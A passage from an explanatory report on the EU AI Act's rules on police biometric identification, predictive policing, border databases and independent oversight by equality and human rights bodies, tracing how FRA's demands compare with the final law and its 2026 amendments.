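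4. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
5. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits of time and place. They may not take a decision that harms someone on the basis of the system's output alone.
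6. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

These exceptions closely resemble the ones FRA considered acceptable in 2019, but they were already in the Commission's 2021 bill, and the resemblance does not show how much FRA contributed. The Act did not adopt FRA's special caution about demonstrations. Police looking for a murder suspect may ask to scan a march, and a judge has to decide whether that is proportionate.

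Article 5 also bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so data protection law is the main limit on a supermarket that scans its customers' faces. The Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, according to Kolman's FRA slides, *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence* (2025).

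### Recordings, predictions and national security

The rules are looser when the police identify someone later from a recording. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and does not ban it. To search recordings for a particular suspect, the police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, for example by comparing a robber's face on a shop's camera with a police database.

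The search must concern a specific offence, but the offence need not be serious, although Parliament had wanted that requirement. The police may not run a search that has no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. These rules take effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. It may matter little to the woman on the march, though, whether the police identify her the same afternoon or the following week.

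The ban on predicting crime is also partial. It covers software that bases its prediction solely on profiling a person or assessing his personality. For example, the police may not use AI to predict that a man will commit burglary based only on his nationality, debts and car. They may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linking him to a crime.

This ban covers predictions about places only if they involve profiling individuals, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses also concerns individuals. Software that only directs patrols to particular districts, like the program in FRA's simulated city, can therefore fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties. The civil society coalition had asked for a ban on such software. O'Flaherty had asked only for constant human review and testing, which the Act does not require in these cases.

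The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. Governments had a sound legal reason for this exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Access Now's coalition objected to a blanket exemption, and it can be difficult to decide which uses are "exclusively" for national security. The Act applies if the police borrow an intelligence service's system to look for a thief, but none of the six steps applies if the service itself scans a demonstration and calls it national security. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind the service, and O'Flaherty rejected secrecy as an excuse for avoiding oversight.

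### Border databases and the definition of AI

O'Flaherty's first demand in Dublin was a broad definition of AI. He feared that an overly sophisticated one would leave out the databases at Europe's borders "because they are very basic AI." He had been concerned about these databases for years. In 2018, FRA reported that about half of the border and visa officials it interviewed acknowledged mistakes in the data. Biometric Update's *EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports on risks of biometric IT systems* lists misspelled names and fingerprints assigned to the wrong person among these mistakes. In Dublin he gave the example of a child the authorities had registered as an adult.

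The Act's final definition of AI is narrower than the one in the Commission's 2021 bill, which included statistical methods and systems built on logical rules. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The definition therefore covers a program that learned from examples how to match faces, but not a database that only stores and retrieves records.

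The EU's new Entry/Exit System could harm travellers in ways the AI Act probably does not cover. The system registers the fingerprints, faces and border crossings of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, and it has been fully operational since April 2026, according to oiip's *Algorithmic Truth-Making*. When the system was still a proposal, FRA warned that it might automatically list a traveller as having overstayed if she entered on one passport and left on another. A computer can make this mistake just by counting days and looking for an exit record. That is probably not AI under the Act, but the mistake could still lead to her detention.

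O'Flaherty was right that a narrow definition would miss serious harm, but it is less clear that the AI Act was the place to deal with it. A definition broad enough to include every database would cover a great deal of ordinary software, and the traveller mainly needs a quick way to correct her record. FRA had proposed a more direct solution in 2015, requiring officers to check the list before acting on it. In that year's survey, half the travellers doubted they could easily have an error corrected.

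The EU is linking the Entry/Exit System to five other large databases, and FRA has warned that unreliable data in the system may also harm people in other procedures, such as asylum applications.

According to Kolman's timeline, any AI systems in these databases that are in service before August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act, more than seven years after O'Flaherty's Dublin speech. The Article 5 bans already apply to them, but the ban on live identification does not cover border control points, because the Act does not count these as publicly accessible places.

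FRA is still working on both subjects. In October 2025 it published *Entry/Exit System* (2025), which gives border guards guidance on the new system and is based on fieldwork at ten border crossings in six countries. Its present director, Sirpa Rautio, said in *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026* (2026) that the agency was also researching remote biometric identification by the police and AI use in asylum and immigration decisions.

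## Independent oversight and the role of equality and human rights bodies

Most providers of high-risk AI will assess for themselves whether their systems meet the Act's requirements. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body before sale, according to the text of the AI Omnibus on EUR-Lex. Deployers also write their own impact assessments. O'Flaherty wanted independent bodies to check these assessments and people harmed by AI to have a remedy, such as compensation or a new decision.

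### Who should oversee AI

In December 2020, O'Flaherty called for existing bodies to carry out risk assessments, or at least monitor them. He named equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination; national human rights institutions (NHRIs), whose mandate covers all human rights; and data protection authorities.

Equality and human rights bodies are independent of the companies and ministries that want to use AI, and many have experience of handling complaints. But an equality body that had assessed a benefits system could hardly judge a later complaint about it impartially. O'Flaherty's fallback was the better proposal because monitoring other people's assessments avoids most of that conflict.

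In Dublin in 2023, O'Flaherty asked for human rights specialists within the oversight system and said that overseers needed enough money for the job. He also had the impression that the people designing oversight systems around Europe had not yet realised how demanding the work would be. The Omnibus later supported his view, as one of its stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules was that countries had been late in setting up their national authorities.

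In 2020 O'Flaherty complained that remedies for harm from AI were underdeveloped and hard to use. In Dublin he said that every violation should have a remedy, but he accepted that a separate law might provide it. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so people harmed by AI must rely on the Act's own procedures and on other laws.

FRA also addressed the bill in its annual reports. Its *Fundamental Rights Report 2022* (2022) discussed the challenges of regulating AI from a fundamental rights perspective, and its *Fundamental Rights Report 2023* (2023) returned to the subject in the chapter on the information society. According to EURoma (2023), a European network on Roma inclusion, FRA wanted the AI Act to contain guarantees as strong as those in the Digital Services Act. Seynaeve's *Aid to refugees, hate speech, child poverty* reported the same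 request as a call for "solid" safeguards.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce their risks and to undergo audits. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks, but most of these providers face no regular outside audit.

### Transparency and the two objections to it

O'Flaherty said that transparency could have come first or last on his Dublin list, because everything else depended on it. Overseers cannot judge whether a benefits system was properly tested if they cannot find out what data it learned from, and a claimant has no reason to complain about the software if she does not know it scored her application. O'Flaherty had made a similar point when FRA published its 2020 report, saying that people need to know when AI is used, how it works and how to challenge its decisions, according to Business Recorder's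 *EU rights watchdog warns of pitfalls in use of AI*.

O'Flaherty had often heard that transparency was impossible. At one conference, a doctor doing medical research told him that nobody knew how the technology reached its good results, so he should leave it alone. O'Flaherty replied that developers can at least describe what they do, explain how they tested the system and show what data they put into it.

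This is a good answer for overseers. FRA found bias in its own speech models by changing one word at a time, without having to work out how the models reached their scores. The answer is less useful to a claimant who wants to know why an office rejected her, because she cannot learn the reason from a description of the training data. In 2020, O'Flaherty had asked for more than this, including explanations of how automated systems reach their decisions.

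A developer may also have built its system on another company's general-purpose model and know little about that model's data. The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), offers some help. If a national regulator cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about such a model, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, for that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

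The other objection was that some uses of AI must stay secret. O'Flaherty, speaking about national security, called this even less convincing and pointed out that judges already oversee security services without revealing their secrets.

His example shows that outsiders can oversee secret work, but it does not show that equality bodies would be among them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems, the Act requires the technical documentation to stay on their premises. Only staff with the right security clearance from the market surveillance authority may see it. Systems used exclusively for national security fall outside the Act.

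O'Flaherty said his reply did not cover commercial secrets, although secrecy about them had hampered FRA's research on predictive policing. The Act addresses this by letting authorities see confidential business information and requiring them to protect it.

### What the equality and human rights networks wanted

The national bodies made their own demands through two European networks, Equinet for equality bodies and ENNHRI for NHRIs. Together the networks represented more than 60 authorities in over 40 countries. Equinet (2023) had warned in July that the bill was unclear about how anyone would enforce equality law and could weaken existing protection against discrimination. During the trilogue, Equinet and ENNHRI set out seven demands in their joint statement. The networks agreed with O'Flaherty about expertise and resources but went further in several respects.

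The networks differed most from O'Flaherty on complaints. In Dublin, he had asked for a path to a remedy for a person whose dignity an AI system had violated, which helps only if the person finds out and comes forward. People often do not know that an AI system has discriminated against them, so the networks wanted equality bodies and national human rights institutions to be able to complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim.

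The networks also wanted the AI Office to cooperate with national rights bodies, give them access to its technical documentation and notify them whenever it identified a risk to fundamental rights. Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* explained that the Office lacked expertise in these rights, yet would supervise powerful foundation models, the large models on which developers build other AI products. The networks asked for independent testers who understood equality and fundamental rights to examine all such models. In Dublin, O'Flaherty mentioned general-purpose AI only to argue that systems must be tested where people use them.

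O'Flaherty's 2020 position on impact assessments was more ambitious than that of the networks, who asked only that deployers seek the views of network members. The networks had an interest in winning powers and money for their members, but those members also handle complaints and go to court, so they know what obstacles victims face.

### What the Act allows each body to do

The final Act divides the work between several kinds of body, and gives some rights to individuals.

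| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Investigate a system and order its correction or withdrawal | Award compensation to a victim |
| Article 77 body | Obtain information and documents, and request a technical test | Order changes to a system or take it off the market |
| Any person or organisation | Complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Insist on an investigation |
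| Person affected by a high-risk system's output | Obtain an explanation from the deployer (Article 86) | Demand the provider's technical documentation |
| FRA | Advise through the Act's advisory forum | Investigate or decide a case |

Market surveillance authorities have most of the power. If they find that a system breaks the rules, they can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. They can also act against a system that follows the rules but still endangers fundamental rights, after consulting the relevant Article 77 body. Article 70 requires countries to give these authorities adequate resources and staff whose expertise includes fundamental rights, which on paper meets O'Flaherty's demand for human rights specialists.

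Article 77 bodies are the authorities, such as equality bodies, that enforce fundamental rights law. The Commission's 2021 bill already gave them access to an AI system's documents. Like O'Flaherty's proposal four months earlier, it relied on existing bodies, but it did not ask them to assess the system's risks.

Article 85 largely meets the networks' demand on complaints. Any "natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain, even without a victim. An equality body with legal personality can therefore complain in its own name. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can also act on complaints about systems it supervises.

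FRA has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, which brings together companies, civil society and academics to advise the Commission and national governments. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a civil society group and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

FRA may have more practical influence on the committee that writes the Act's technical standards, which it had recently joined when Rautio spoke in April 2026. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so a weak standard on bias would affect every system built to it.

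### How the Omnibus changed Article 77

Under the original Article 77, a rights body could use the Act to request documents directly from a company and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus requires the body to make the request through that authority instead. The authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

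This could help a small equality body, which no longer has to pursue a software company in another country by itself. The amended article now covers information as well as documents, requires a machine-readable format and is no longer limited to the high-risk uses listed in the Act. However, the rights body now depends on how quickly another authority acts, and the law sets no deadline in days. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so the change matters most to those without such power.

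*The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concluded that the amendments as a whole weaken the Act. The new Article 77 less clearly weakens it, because it gives rights bodies access to more material but by a less direct route.

Articles 77, 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone them. But rights bodies still have few documents to request, because the duties to produce most of the relevant ones start only in December 2027.

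### A rejected benefits claim

Suppose that in 2029 a benefits office refuses housing benefit to a Roma woman. The office uses software, introduced the year before, that estimates how likely an application is to be fraudulent. She suspects discrimination and could proceed as follows:

1. She asks the office for an explanation under Article 86. The office must tell her what part the software played and the main elements of the decision. It replies that the software gave her a high risk score, partly because of her address, and that an official then rejected her application.
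2. She complains to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority registers the complaint but does not open an investigation.
3. She turns to the national equality body, which asks the authority for the provider's technical documentation and the office's impact assessment. The authority obtains both and passes them on.
4. The documents show that the provider compared error rates for men and women but never for Roma applicants. The equality body still cannot tell whether the software discriminates, so it sends the authority a reasoned request for a test.
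5. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The testers run 1,000 invented applications through the software twice, changing only the address from a mixed neighbourhood to a mainly Roma one. The software flags 60 applications the first time and 180 the second.
6. The authority orders the provider to correct the software or withdraw it.

The explanation in the first step could not have proved discrimination, because it concerned only one person, and showing discrimination requires comparing her treatment with other people's. The test makes that comparison and does not require anyone to explain how the software works, much as O'Flaherty argued. It also gives the equality body far better evidence than the claimant's letters could have.

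But to get her housing benefit, she still has to appeal or go to court under other laws. The equality body must keep the documents it obtained confidential, so it may not be allowed to give them to her lawyer. She also has to know that the equality body exists, and FRA's surveys have found that awareness of these bodies is limited, even among groups at risk of discrimination.

### New powers without new staff

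In 2024, the EU separately strengthened equality bodies through Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, which set standards for them. Governments must consult equality bodies on laws and policies that concern equal treatment, and the bodies can ask public authorities what they have done about the bodies' recommendations. FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026) reports that Italy and Spain have set up new equality bodies since then, and that the Netherlands has merged its municipal anti-discrimination services into one.

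National human rights institutions (NHRIs) and ombuds institutions, which investigate complaints about public authorities, have no comparable guarantees in EU law. Belgium, Czechia, Italy, Malta, Romania and Slovakia still have no NHRI that fully meets the Paris Principles, the international standards for such institutions. Hungary's NHRI has dropped from A to B accreditation. People who want an NHRI to look into an AI system will therefore get very different help depending on where they live.

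Each country had to publish its list of Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024 and keep it up to date. Rautio associates the role with data protection authorities, equality bodies, NHRIs, ombuds institutions and consumer protection bodies, a broader group than the one O'Flaherty named in 2020. The broader group brings in more expertise, but a claimant may find it harder to work out whom to approach. Rautio warned that many of these institutions work in a fragmented system where several bodies share responsibility.

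Her main warning was that many of these institutions must take on their new role "without any increase in human or financial resources". Article 70 requires enough staff for market surveillance authorities but not for Article 77 bodies. FRA planned to bring many of these bodies together in Vienna in the autumn of 2026 to discuss the problem.

Some governments have gone in the opposite direction. In 2025, Belgium's federal government agreed to cut the budget of Unia, the country's equality body, by 25 percent. National rights bodies also face political pressure. About a fifth reported difficulties such as legal changes that affected their independence, or intimidation and online attacks against their leaders. The Commission published this finding on 3 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026). It also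 said that the bodies need reliable resources and technical expertise.

FRA argued in 2025 that self-assessment works only when well-resourced independent bodies back it up. In the benefits case, an equality body that could not afford technical staff could still ask for the documents in step three, but it might not notice that the provider had never tested the software on Roma applicants, and so would have no reason to request the test.
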